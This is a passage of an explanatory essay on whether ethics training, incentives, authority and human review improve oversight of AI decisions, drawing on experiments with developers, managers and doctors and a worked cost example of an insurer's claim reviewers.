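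Researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half of each group that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. Everyone then answered 11 dilemmas on topics such as collecting users' data, being honest with customers and reporting problems. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals answered any of the dilemmas. The result for students held when the researchers counted only those who had opened the code or spent at least thirty seconds on the background page.

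The experiment is evidence against the idea that a company can improve decisions by pointing staff to a set of principles. It is much weaker evidence about teaching, because reading a code once is very different from spending weeks discussing cases with a tutor, and because the comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics. Some dilemmas left little room for improvement. In one, 59 of the 63 students said they would stay late at work instead of copying company data to take home. Among the professionals, 100 of 105 already thought ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation.

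Other research on codes of ethics is divided. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies of simulated decisions in other fields that found fewer unethical choices when people had a code, and two that found no significant effect. Longer courses may do better. Nahar and colleagues cite work in health education in which a curriculum built around troubling cases, reflection and discussion improved practitioners' ethical reasoning. But a student who reasons better in a classroom has not yet had to act on that reasoning against an employer's wishes.

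One of McNamara and colleagues' dilemmas resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software cut a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal after finishing the questionnaire, and none of them had been willing to write such software. The other students were significantly more likely to agree to write it. Knowing a vivid example may have helped, as the sticky stories did, but students who follow the news may also differ from their classmates in other ways.

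The professionals' answers to the same dilemma are more worrying. The published counts imply that 42 of the 105 professionals (40%) would have written the cheating software, including 21 of the 49 who had just seen the code of ethics. Among the students, 12 of 63 would have written it. Many of the professionals had worked for years in organisations where someone else decides what to build, which might explain the difference, but the experiment did not test this. At Volkswagen itself, engineers correctly saw that the software was wrong and objected to managers, but the company used it anyway.

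A warning at the moment of decision may work better than general principles. *The Impact of AI Risk Scores on Business Managers’ Ethical Decision-Making* reports an experiment by Domin and Klawitter in which business managers considered whether to deploy an AI system. Those who saw a score summarising the system's risk were less likely to make the unethical choice. The score gave them one relevant fact when they needed it rather than teaching them about ethics in general, so it is closer to good interface design than to training.

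### What information does to managers' intentions

Managers decide whether to buy an AI system and how many people will check its work, so their intentions matter at least as much as a reviewer's. Two large experiments show that information can change those intentions, though managers did not take a course in either one.

Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, surveyed more than 1,000 US managers and randomly assigned them different proposals for regulating AI to read. Reading about regulation made managers attach more importance to safety, privacy, discrimination and transparency, which is also the aim of an ethics course, but it made them less inclined to adopt AI. They intended to spend more on developing an AI strategy, including its ethical side, and less on buying AI software and training existing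 employees to use AI. An insurer whose directors reacted this way might develop a better ethics policy but spend less on teaching claims handlers how the system fails.

In November 2025, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues showed about 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom one of three videos, each about two minutes long (*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, 2025). One summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, another summarised evidence that it displaces workers, and a neutral one gave facts about AI companies. The productivity video had no significant average effect, perhaps because most of the managers already thought well of AI. Managers who watched the job displacement video had intentions to adopt AI or argue for it that were 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations lower than those of the neutral group. About two in three of them scored below the neutral group's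 average, compared with the one in two expected if the video had no effect.

That is a large effect for two minutes of video. But after this warning about jobs, the managers planned not only to use less AI but also to hire less, lowering their hiring plans by about 0.2 standard deviations. They also became no more willing to argue for hiring or against layoffs. Getting managers to think about the consequences for workers does not automatically lead them to employ more people, or to keep the reviewers they have.

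Merritt and colleagues measured intentions straight after the video, so the effect may have faded by the time managers next set a budget. Even so, the two experiments are a reason to check which way a course shifts people's intentions. They also make it hard to treat greater concern about AI as a measure of success, because a concerned manager could hire more reviewers, cancel the project or write a policy.

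Among managers in Merritt and colleagues' neutral group, those who had received more AI training were keener to adopt AI and to advocate for it. Enthusiasts may sign up for more courses, so this doesn't show that the training changed anyone's mind. The finding fits Velasco and colleagues' view that most workplace courses spend more time on how to use AI than on how it causes harm.

### Trained doctors and wrong answers

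Three randomised trials with doctors come closer to measuring conduct, because they recorded how well people performed a task after training rather than what they said they would do. The cases were written vignettes, so no patient was at risk. All three trials concern large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, and they deal with AI literacy more than ethics.

The earliest, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, took place in Pakistan between December 2024 and May 2025. Sixty doctors received training in AI, including LLMs. The researchers then randomly assigned them to use conventional resources with or without an LLM. Experts graded each doctor's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Among the 58 who finished, doctors with the LLM scored 71.4% on average, compared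 with 42.6% for those without it. Both groups took about the same time per case.

Both groups of doctors had the training, so this result can show only the value of the LLM to trained doctors. The LLM working alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors who could consult it, so the doctors, like the people in the meal experiment, lost part of its benefit, whether by not asking, asking badly or rejecting good advice.

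*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes another trial, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations but did not have to. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

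Doctors given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for those whose recommendations had no inserted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the three flawed cases account for the whole unadjusted gap, doctors scored about 23 points lower on those cases. Only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the flawed advice did not reach everyone.

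The trial shows that doctors can still be misled by flawed advice after 20 hours of training, but it cannot show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. Untrained doctors given the same flawed advice might also have scored 73%, in which case the training did nothing, or they might have scored 50%, in which case it helped a great deal. To measure the effect of training, researchers would need to give sound advice to some doctors and flawed advice to others, in both a trained and an untrained group, and check whether the flawed advice lowered the trained doctors' scores less.

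Zwaan and colleagues raise a different objection, that the effect may be ordinary misinformation. Doctors might do just as badly after a wrong suggestion from a senior colleague or a mistake in a textbook. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, and the doctors had the case notes and conventional resources to check against. But no one in the trial received the same errors from a human source, so we can't tell whether the doctors trusted the advice because it came from a machine.

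The harm to a patient would be the same in both cases, but the remedy might differ. If doctors defer to machines in particular, a course on how LLMs fail could help. If they tend to accept any confident wrong answer, they need an easy way to check answers from any source. The same applies to the insurer's handlers, who might also accept a wrong refusal from an experienced colleague.

The doctors had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, slightly more than the ten minutes handlers have for a proper review. If doctors who had taken a relevant course missed planted errors at that pace, the insurer has little reason to expect the same course to help handlers catch errors in a ten-second review.

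*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 AI-trained doctors, tested a nudge as an addition to training. All the doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which came with deliberate, clinically significant errors. Every doctor faced the errors, but only the treatment group received the nudge. The nudge showed them how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests, and gave each recommendation a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour, based on average ratings from three other LLMs.

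Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be substantial or barely noticeable. The researchers tested both parts of the nudge together, so the result doesn't show whether the general accuracy figure helped or the whole benefit came from the traffic light. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, since it shows a doctor which cases deserve a second look.

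The nudge also relies on the other models detecting ChatGPT's errors. They have a good chance of detecting errors that a researcher has planted, but a worse chance when all the models are prone to the same error. An insurer that added traffic lights to its claims screen would therefore need to test the lights on its own past mistakes. It would also need to monitor how handlers respond to green lights, because a wrong refusal marked green might get less scrutiny than one with no light.

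The trial offers supporters of training some encouragement, since trained people can do better when something on the screen reminds them to use what they know. It also suggests that part of a training budget would be better spent on prompts and checks that operate during the work. But the doctors in both groups had taken the course, so the trial did not directly compare a nudge with the training itself.

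### When people already see the problem

The evidence for ethics training is strongest where people lack information they could use. There is much less evidence that it helps when people understand an ethical problem and their organisation goes ahead anyway.

In 2026 the Institute of Business Ethics and its research partner Acteon published an interview study of the gap between companies' AI principles and their employees' behaviour. According to Checkpoint eLearning's *Why Good AI Principles Don’t Always Change Behaviour* (2026), they found that turning principles into everyday conduct was harder than it looked, and that organisations may not see the gap in their own practice. For example, an insurer could easily miss it if training records show that every handler has completed the course on challenging AI recommendations, but the handlers spend ten seconds on each file and challenge almost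 none.

Other interviews help to explain such gaps, although interviews cannot show how common they are. In the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), engineers from technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations readily identified risks such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, but many lacked the authority, incentives or organisational support to act on them. By contrast, the data scientists in Nahar and colleagues' study saw no ethical issue in their projects. A company may employ both kinds of people, and a compulsory course on recognising risks would mainly help those who do not already see them.

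A handler at the insurer may not know that the AI's summary leaves out the photographs. An hour of training can fix that by showing the handler a few refused claims where the photographs prove the summary wrong, and the handler will probably welcome it.

The finance executive who wants to cut the department from fifteen handlers to two, by contrast, would learn nothing new from a course on the importance of human oversight. The executive can work out that, with 600 refusals a day, each remaining handler would have 84 seconds per file, and may fully understand what that means for customers. But their bonus may depend on the saving, or the chief executive may already have promised it to shareholders.

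## The case that incentives decide

The finance executive who wants two claims handlers instead of fifteen may be neither careless nor cynical. A common explanation for weak oversight is that almost anyone in that job would make the same cut, because the job rewards it. The argument has three premises:

- Human review has a visible cost. Reviewers' pay appears in every budget, and the time they take appears in the figures on how fast the insurer settles claims.
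- The benefit of review is harm avoided, which is hard to see. When review fails, the harm often falls on people outside the organisation.
- Organisations judge the people who set budgets mainly on cost and speed.

If all this is true, review will shrink unless something makes errors costly to the organisation itself. Nobody there has to want worse decisions.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, notes that a company has to pay for the extra work if it consults the people its system affects or puts an ethicist on the development team, and few people dispute this cost. Mittelstadt also explains that the benefit is harder to see in AI than in medicine, because doctors often learn quickly what their decisions did to a patient, whereas the people who design an AI system may never find out. An insurer is somewhat better placed because it receives complaints. But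 a claimant who believes a wrong refusal letter doesn't complain, and the insurer then counts the claim as correctly closed.

Budgets matter so much partly because different parts of an organisation have different interests. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) gives five explanations for why AI principles fail to shape practice. One, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is that an organisation's units have different incentives, which may or may not favour responsible use of AI. At the insurer, the head of claims gets the credit for a smaller wage bill this year, while the legal department defends the lawsuits two years later. A cut can therefore appeal to the manager who makes it even if it loses the company money.

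### The insurer's sums

Suppose the imaginary insurer now decides 10,000 claims a day, and a person reviews each one. All the numbers here are invented. Reviewers cost $40 an hour. At six minutes a claim, a day's review takes 1,000 hours, or about 143 people working seven hours each, and costs $40,000. At thirty seconds a claim, twelve people can do it for $3,333.

The AI wrongly refuses or underpays 4% of claims, which is 400 errors a day. Careful review catches 60% of these errors and quick review catches 10%. Each missed error does $1,000 of harm, perhaps because damp spreads through a house while the owner saves up for the repair. Most of the affected claimants give up. In 5% of cases the claimant appeals or sues, or a regulator steps in, and the insurer bears the full $1,000.

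| Per day | Six minutes a claim | Thirty seconds a claim | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' pay | $40,000 | $3,333 | $0 |
| Errors caught | 240 | 40 | 0 |
| Errors missed | 160 | 360 | 400 |
| Harm from missed errors | $160,000 | $360,000 | $400,000 |
| Share of harm the insurer bears (5%) | $8,000 | $18,000 | $20,000 |
| Insurer's total cost | $48,000 | $21,333 | $20,000 |

Cutting review from six minutes to thirty seconds saves the insurer $36,667 a day in pay but lets through 200 more errors. Those errors cost the insurer $10,000, so it still gains $26,667. Claimants and the insurer together lose $200,000 from the errors, more than five times the saving in pay.

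The cut stops saving the insurer money once about 18% of the extra errors come back ($36,667 ÷ $200,000). An appeal that claimants could complete on a phone in five minutes might raise the share that far. A regulator could instead leave the share at 5% and make each returned error more expensive. Only 10 of the 200 extra errors come back at that rate, so each would have to cost the insurer about $3,667 to cancel the saving. If the penalty were smaller, the insurer could pay it and carry on, which Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, call a "fine is a price" attitude.

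The same method can also justify cutting careful review. As the AI makes fewer errors, careful review prevents less harm for the same pay. At an error rate of about 0.73%, the extra $36,667 spent on careful review prevents an equal amount of extra harm. Below that rate, the extra spending exceeds the extra harm prevented, including harm to claimants, and the insurer could do more good by spending the money elsewhere.

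But the insurer has no financial reason to wait for the AI to become that accurate. As long as only 5% of errors come back, the cut saves it money at any error rate below about 14.7%. The argument about incentives is mostly about the wide range between 0.73% and 14.7%, where the cut is profitable for the insurer but does more harm than it saves.

The result depends heavily on what share of errors careful reviewers catch, which experiments can measure. If they caught 20% instead of 60%, careful review would prevent only $40,000 more harm than quick review, barely more than its extra cost.

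The $1,000 also leaves out the claim payment itself, which the insurer keeps when a wrong refusal goes unchallenged. Including it would make the cut more tempting. Overpayments have the opposite effect, because the insurer bears their whole cost. An insurer that cared only about these sums would therefore tend to check payments closely and refusals lightly. Allianz, however, has promised in Australia to send possible rejections to experienced handlers. Reputation, law and ordinary decency may all help explain that promise, and a calculation based on direct costs leaves them out.

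### What people inside companies report

An imaginary insurer can show that the argument is coherent, but not that real companies behave this way. The largest collection of evidence is about responsible AI work, which includes tasks such as bias testing, documentation and risk review that an organisation uses to try to apply its AI principles. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how companies do this work.

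Deng and colleagues started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They included peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025 that drew on evidence from industry practitioners, such as interviews, surveys or workshops. They excluded papers that only proposed a tool or covered only public bodies, academics or end users.

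Studies of AI practitioners show real progress. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work, and some discovered biases by accident. Studies since 2023 describe established procedures for fairness testing, specialist jobs in responsible AI, and toolkits that practitioners adapt to their own products. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they perceived a broader shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

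Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Companies tend to assign engineers to building the model first. Product teams set the timetable, which may allow only a superficial check for bias. Leaders often resist calls for responsible AI work that would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners said colleagues avoided the work and chose projects with more resources, and others feared their own procedures were becoming a box-ticking exercise. Start-ups under pressure to survive find it even harder than large technology companies to make room for the work.

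Whether the public learns of a harm also seems to matter. Metcalf and colleagues reported in 2019 that some organisations told staff to respond to "public calamities", and ideally avoid them, instead of actively looking for harmful biases. That instruction makes sense for a company that faces consequences only for harms the public hears about.

The cases in which leaders did support the work also fit the argument, because customers, managers or legislators had given people inside the company a reason to care about work that previously brought them little reward. Some companies backed explainability after customers asked for it. Others made good documentation part of their employees' performance targets, and those employees kept it up even though it was laborious. Practitioners also won resources by pointing to regulation, including laws that had not yet taken effect.

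Of the papers Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. The evidence therefore consists largely of people's own accounts of what holds them back. These accounts may overstate the lack of funding, since staff in most departments think their work deserves more money. The number of papers also can't show that priorities are the main obstacle, because Deng and colleagues give the same figure, more than 120, for papers reporting that priorities are an obstacle and for papers reporting that practitioners lack expertise and training.

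The participants were mainly American and European, and only nine papers included anyone from Asia. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, and all nine had published papers that qualified for the review. Microsoft researchers have little obvious reason to exaggerate how badly companies treat responsible AI work, so readers have more reason to be cautious about the progress the review reports than about the complaints.

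A bigger limitation for the insurer is that these studies mostly concern people who build AI rather than those who check its decisions every day. A developer's bias test and a handler's review may compete for money in different budgets.

Publication records provide evidence that doesn't rely on interviews. Strauss, Moure and colleagues, in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and compared five leading AI companies with six universities. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on pre-release work, such as alignment and testing, while their attention to problems in deployed systems, such as bias, declined. Strauss and colleagues attribute the decline to commercial imperatives and to concern about existential risk. Only the first of these is a financial incentive,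 and the paper counts don't establish whether either caused the decline.

### Why thirty-second reviews survive

With the figures invented for the insurer, quick review costs $3,333 a day and reduces the insurer's share of the harm by only $2,000. Abolishing review would save the insurer another $1,333 a day, so if it keeps a nominal review, it presumably gets some other benefit from it.

One benefit of nominal review is that it reassures outsiders. The insurer can still truthfully say that a person reviews every claim, and customers can't easily find out that each review takes thirty seconds. Mittelstadt similarly argues that when a voluntary code of ethics has no clear and enforceable obligations, developers give up nothing by signing it but can improve their reputation immediately.

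AI policies seem to follow the same pattern. *Sceptical by design* (Blasco-Arcas and Lee, 2026) reports that 75% of organisations have adopted AI use policies, but fewer than half monitor their systems for accuracy or misuse. A company can write a policy in a few meetings, while monitoring costs money for as long as the system runs.

Procedures can reassure courts too. Deng and colleagues cite Edelman's research on how employers responded to laws against discrimination. Because the laws were ambiguous, employers set up professional human resources procedures, which courts could treat as evidence of diligence even when the employers' underlying practices had not changed. A court might treat an insurer's record of 10,000 human reviews a day in the same way.

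A nominal reviewer also provides somebody to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this role after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone forms when people hold a human operator responsible for a failure in an automated system that the operator had little control over. It protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human.

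One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and less than two weeks later a newspaper headline blamed the accident "primarily on human error". But the control room didn't directly display the level of cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. They were misled because that tank stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging, and had chosen to keep the reactor running.

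In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver. A video showed the driver glancing down before the impact. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian as a person. The car's manufacturer had fitted automatic braking that would probably have stopped the car in time, but Uber's system switched that feature off when it was driving.

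Formal rules can make a moral crumple zone more likely. Under American certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over in an emergency. People perform badly when they suddenly have to take control, but if the pilot fails, the autopilot has still met the standard, so only the pilot can be faulted.

An insurer could write its procedures in much the same way. Suppose its manual requires handlers to check that every refusal is correct and allows them to open any file. If a journalist finds a family living under a leaking ceiling after their claim was refused, the insurer can look up who approved the refusal and point to the instruction the handler ignored. It need not mention that a proper review would have taken six minutes, the time allowed for twelve claims.

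Elish does not think that every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and people blamed its software and manufacturer. The operators could not see the fault, and the accidents became widely known only after months of investigation. Wrong refusals also tend to come to light slowly, so the public might blame the insurer rather than its handlers.

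Elish is also writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. The insurer would normally still owe the family the money, whichever employee approved the refusal. Elish also allows that operators can end up in a moral crumple zone without anyone intending it. An insurer might keep its thirty-second review out of habit and discover how useful it is for deflecting blame only after something goes wrong.

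### Are the principles too vague?

Mittelstadt is best known for an explanation that has less to do with budgets. By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many had settled on a set resembling the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argues that such principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks:

- Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a formal duty to the patient, while companies that develop AI owe their main duty to shareholders.
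- Medicine has a long history of failures and reforms that have given it detailed standards for what a good doctor does.
- Hospitals have review committees, precedents and other tested ways to turn a principle into a decision about a particular patient.
- A negligent doctor can lose their licence, but most software developers don't need a licence to practise.

Without this support, words such as "fairness" and "dignity" are too vague for a developer to apply. People with opposing political views can all sign a statement that AI should be fair, and only discover that they disagree when someone has to build the system. On this view, an organisation can fail to act on its principles because it never settled what they required.

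Engineers have since made many principles more concrete. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies and found a shift towards mechanisms such as audit logs, alerts when a system's data changes, and automatic rules that can block the release of an unsafe model. Relatively few of the studies had tested these mechanisms in realistic production settings, and their use in real systems remains limited. The mechanisms may just need more time. Ruster (2025) is less hopeful, arguing in *Responsible AI Practices* that the barriers to responsible AI are systemic while the existing technical remedies are narrow.

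A precise rule would still cost money to follow. "Spend at least six minutes on every claim" leaves little room for interpretation, but it costs the imaginary insurer $36,667 a day more than a thirty-second rule. Vagueness matters mainly because it makes that money easier to save, since a promise that a person reviews every claim sets no minimum time.

Mittelstadt also appeals to incentives, arguing that companies may discard ethical considerations that conflict with commercial aims and that employees who put the public first often suffer serious personal consequences. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which having a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation built the code into its culture and actively enforced it. Mittelstadt's remedies include licences for people who develop high-risk AI and more scrutiny of organisations and their business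 models. Both would change incentives more than clearer wording would.

### Is there a gap at all?

In *The Gaps that Never Were*, Ruster and Davis (2025) found that people in three start-ups developed principles and practices together, and that the values behind them changed over time. They question the assumption, made in the discussion so far, that an organisation first adopts a principle and then fails to live up to it. Researchers often describe a gap between principles and practice, and offer toolkits and guidelines to bridge it. This metaphor implies that the two are separate and fixed, and that work proceeds in a straight line from one to the other.

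The insurer's staff might also work out what a fair review requires by reviewing claims. If they learn that most claims need only thirty seconds, shorter reviews could reflect better judgement. Ruster and Davis are right that an outsider who compares what the insurer's website says with what its staff do could mistake this change for a broken promise. But the organisations they studied were working on their principles, and others may be less sincere. The number of wrong refusals also matters more to claimants than whether the cause should be called a "gap".

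Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviews about AI systems used against human trafficking challenge the incentive argument more directly. One investigator gave privacy little weight because personal data could help uncover serious abuse. Another had almost nothing to say when asked whether demographic indicators might lead to profiling by nationality or race. Neither was trying to save on staff, so that incentive does not explain their answers.

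Other participants described limits consistent with the incentive argument. A researcher wanted to spend time with the people who would use a tool for detecting forced labour, but had neither the resources nor the mandate, and lost motivation. A participant in enterprise technology said that "we still need to drive revenue first". By contrast, a team that had done careful fieldwork credited the "luxury of time" at its research institute. Non-profits also face these pressures. An adviser to civil society organisations said that "the customer of a non-profit project is the donor", not the person the project is meant to help.

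Do-Ngoc and Carmel conclude that the remedy an organisation needs depends on the stage at which a concern is lost. People who have not noticed a harm need to hear from those it affects, while people who have noticed it but can't act need resources and authority. Changing the insurer's bonus scheme would do little to help a manager who has never realised that the AI misreads photographs.

*Navigating the responsible AI landscape* (Cools, 2025) drew on 22 expert interviews from 2023 and found a discernible gap between the BBC's principles of transparency and explainability and its practice. This gap is hard to blame entirely on profit because the BBC has no shareholders, though it does have budgets and deadlines.

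People can also turn a duty into a formality because they see no point in it. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied an AI start-up with about ten people in development and related roles, where Jarvers was the governance officer. The company was preparing for EU AI Act rules that did not yet apply to its products. In a workshop on 14 requirements, staff favoured those that would help their own development work or users, but saw verification requirements as box-ticking.

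### Doubts that never reach anyone with authority

Some organisations have ethics boards, named officers and written procedures, and still fail to stop a harmful system. Blasco-Arcas and Lee argue that weak incentives and missing lines of authority cannot explain these failures. They think organised doubt is missing. Somebody has to question a particular system in a particular use, and the question has to reach a person who can act on it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* describes a related problem, that responsibility for AI principles is "widely shared but rarely owned".

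Blasco-Arcas and Lee give the example of Meta, which owns Facebook. In October 2025 the French rights ombudsman ruled that Facebook's system for delivering job advertisements discriminated by gender. It had shown advertisements for mechanics almost exclusively to men and those for preschool teachers almost exclusively to women. Meta had already restricted how advertisers could target people, but the discrimination arose in the delivery algorithm, which determined who saw an advertisement regardless of what the advertiser intended. According to Blasco-Arcas and Lee, Meta, its advertisers and regulators had all been alert to gender bias, but none of them questioned that algorithm.

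A supporter of the incentive argument could reply that Meta makes its money from advertising, so finding a problem in the delivery algorithm would have cost it the most. The case doesn't show why people failed to look there, so incentives may still have played a part.

They also dispute that scrutiny is a net cost. They cite a 2026 PwC study in which 20% of organisations captured 74% of the economic value of AI, and these leaders were 1.7 times as likely as others to operate a responsible AI framework. But companies that already profit from AI can more easily afford such a framework, so it may not have caused their success. If careful review does pay for itself in the long run, the finance executive is mistaken about the company's interests, and better accounting might correct the mistake.

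Authority and incentives are hard to separate because organisations also decide how to reward the people they give authority to. Suppose the insurer lets its head of quality veto any cut in reviewers. If the problem is that handlers' doubts don't reach anyone who can act on them, telling the head of quality that thirty seconds is too short should be enough. If incentives decide, much depends on the head of quality's targets. Someone whose bonus rises as the department's costs fall may hear every warning and still seldom use the veto.

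Blasco-Arcas and Lee suggest that managers look for one occasion in the past year when internal doubt changed a decision about deploying AI. An occasion when acting on the doubt was expensive would be more informative. For example, the insurer might have restored six-minute reviews in a quarter when it was already over budget, because handlers warned that the AI was misreading photographs.

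## The case for fewer human reviewers, and whether reviewers catch errors

The insurer's calculations assumed that careful handlers catch 60% of the AI's errors, and left out the correct decisions that handlers overturn by mistake. If handlers catch too few errors or overturn too many correct decisions, the finance executive who wants fewer reviewers may be right, regardless of what the bonus scheme rewards.

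With 10,000 claims a day and an error rate of 4%, the AI gets 400 claims wrong and 9,600 right. Handlers who catch 60% of the errors correct 240 claims. If they also overturn 2.5% of the correct decisions, they introduce 240 new errors, and the insurer has spent $40,000 that day without reducing the total. The more accurate the AI is, the fewer correct decisions handlers can overturn before review stops helping. At an error rate of 1%, handlers correct 60 claims, and overturning about 0.6% of the correct decisions cancels that benefit. Missed errors and wrongly overturned decisions may do different amounts of harm, but the insurer needs to know the rates of both before it can say that review helps.

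### Taking people out of routine decisions

In a 2026 interview with The Register, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argued against having people routinely approve an AI agent's actions. They start well, Brandwine said, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that Brandwine compared them to a nurse in a hospital emergency room, who responds to every alarm on the first day but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms and eventually fails to respond to a real emergency.

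Amazon's alternative to having a person approve each step is to limit what each agent can do, log which agent acted on whose behalf, and hold the person who deployed an agent responsible for any damage it causes.

Brandwine offered experience and an analogy but no measurements. Amazon also sells AI agents, and Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, points out that a human check on every action would slow those agents to human speed. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon introduced extra reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted code changes after a series of incidents in which it lost orders, although it said only one involved AI tools directly. This is compatible with Brandwine's position, because a senior engineer who studies a few risky changes has a very different job from someone who approves hundreds of routine ones.

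In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) argues more carefully that organisations should use human monitors only where evidence shows they prevent harm. Walter cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations. Under this rule, the insurer would have to test its handlers on claims with known answers before relying on them as a safeguard.

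Opponents of routine review can also suggest better uses for the money, such as audits. Suppose the insurer stops reviewing every claim and instead has experienced handlers spend half an hour on each of 300 randomly chosen claims a day, which costs $6,000. If the AI's error rate is 4%, they should find about 12 errors a day, or 60 in a five-day week. If a software update then raises the error rate to 6%, the weekly count should rise to about 90, an increase too large to attribute to chance. Engineers can then correct the fault for every customer, whereas handlers with thirty seconds per claim might approve the same faulty refusals for months.

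An audit of 300 claims doesn't directly help the other 388 customers whose claims the AI gets wrong each day. They would have to appeal, and on the earlier assumption only 5% of errors come back to the insurer. To match careful review, which left 160 errors a day uncorrected, the insurer would have to use the audit findings to cut the AI's error rate from 4% to about 1.6%, or make appeals so easy that most of the affected customers win one. Either may be possible, but an insurer that dismisses its reviewers before planning the audits has done neither.

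### Why it is hard to watch a system that usually works

A handler who spends six minutes on each claim gets through 70 a day. If the software's error rate is 4%, about three of those claims contain a mistake. At 0.5%, there is about one mistake every three days, and nearly every careful check confirms the software's recommendation.

In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Wharton professor Gérard Cachon argues that better AI makes attention more expensive, because workers put in less effort when they expect to find nothing, and a firm has to pay more to keep them looking. Suppose an insurer's claims handler values the effort of a careful check at $2, and a careful check always finds the error if there is one. If one claim in 25 is wrong, a bonus of $50 per error found is enough to make checking worthwhile. If one in 200 is wrong, the bonus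 has to be $400. The insurer could pay for time instead, but it would then need some way to know that the handler was reading the file.

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a related problem in industrial control rooms. Designers automate what they can and leave operators the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Even a motivated person struggles to concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Operators also lose skills they no longer practise, so they may be unprepared when an emergency demands unusual skill. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has little basis for judging when to overrule it.

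Bainbridge also saw that the first operators of an automated plant could rely on skills they had learned by running it manually, but their successors would never learn those skills. The insurer's current handlers have decided thousands of claims themselves, but a handler who joins next year and only checks the AI's recommendations will not have that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which need people to step in least often, may need the greatest investment in training those people.

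Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend this concern to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that long use of automated systems weakens the critical thinking that oversight requires, while developers tell users to check an agent's work but give them almost no means of doing so. But they want developers to keep human overseers and give their needs the same priority as the agent's capabilities. The same psychological evidence can therefore support dismissing reviewers or spending more on them. The choice depends on how many errors reviewers catch with proper support, which a position paper can't establish.

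Experience may not protect reviewers either. In a study of 50 mammography readers described in The Transmitter, the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Six readers are too few to support a general rule, but the physician trials also found that doctors with AI training accepted wrong advice. The insurer shouldn't assume that its best handlers are immune to automation bias.

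### A hundred experiments on people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone (Hedges' g = -0.23, 95% confidence interval -0.39 to -0.07).

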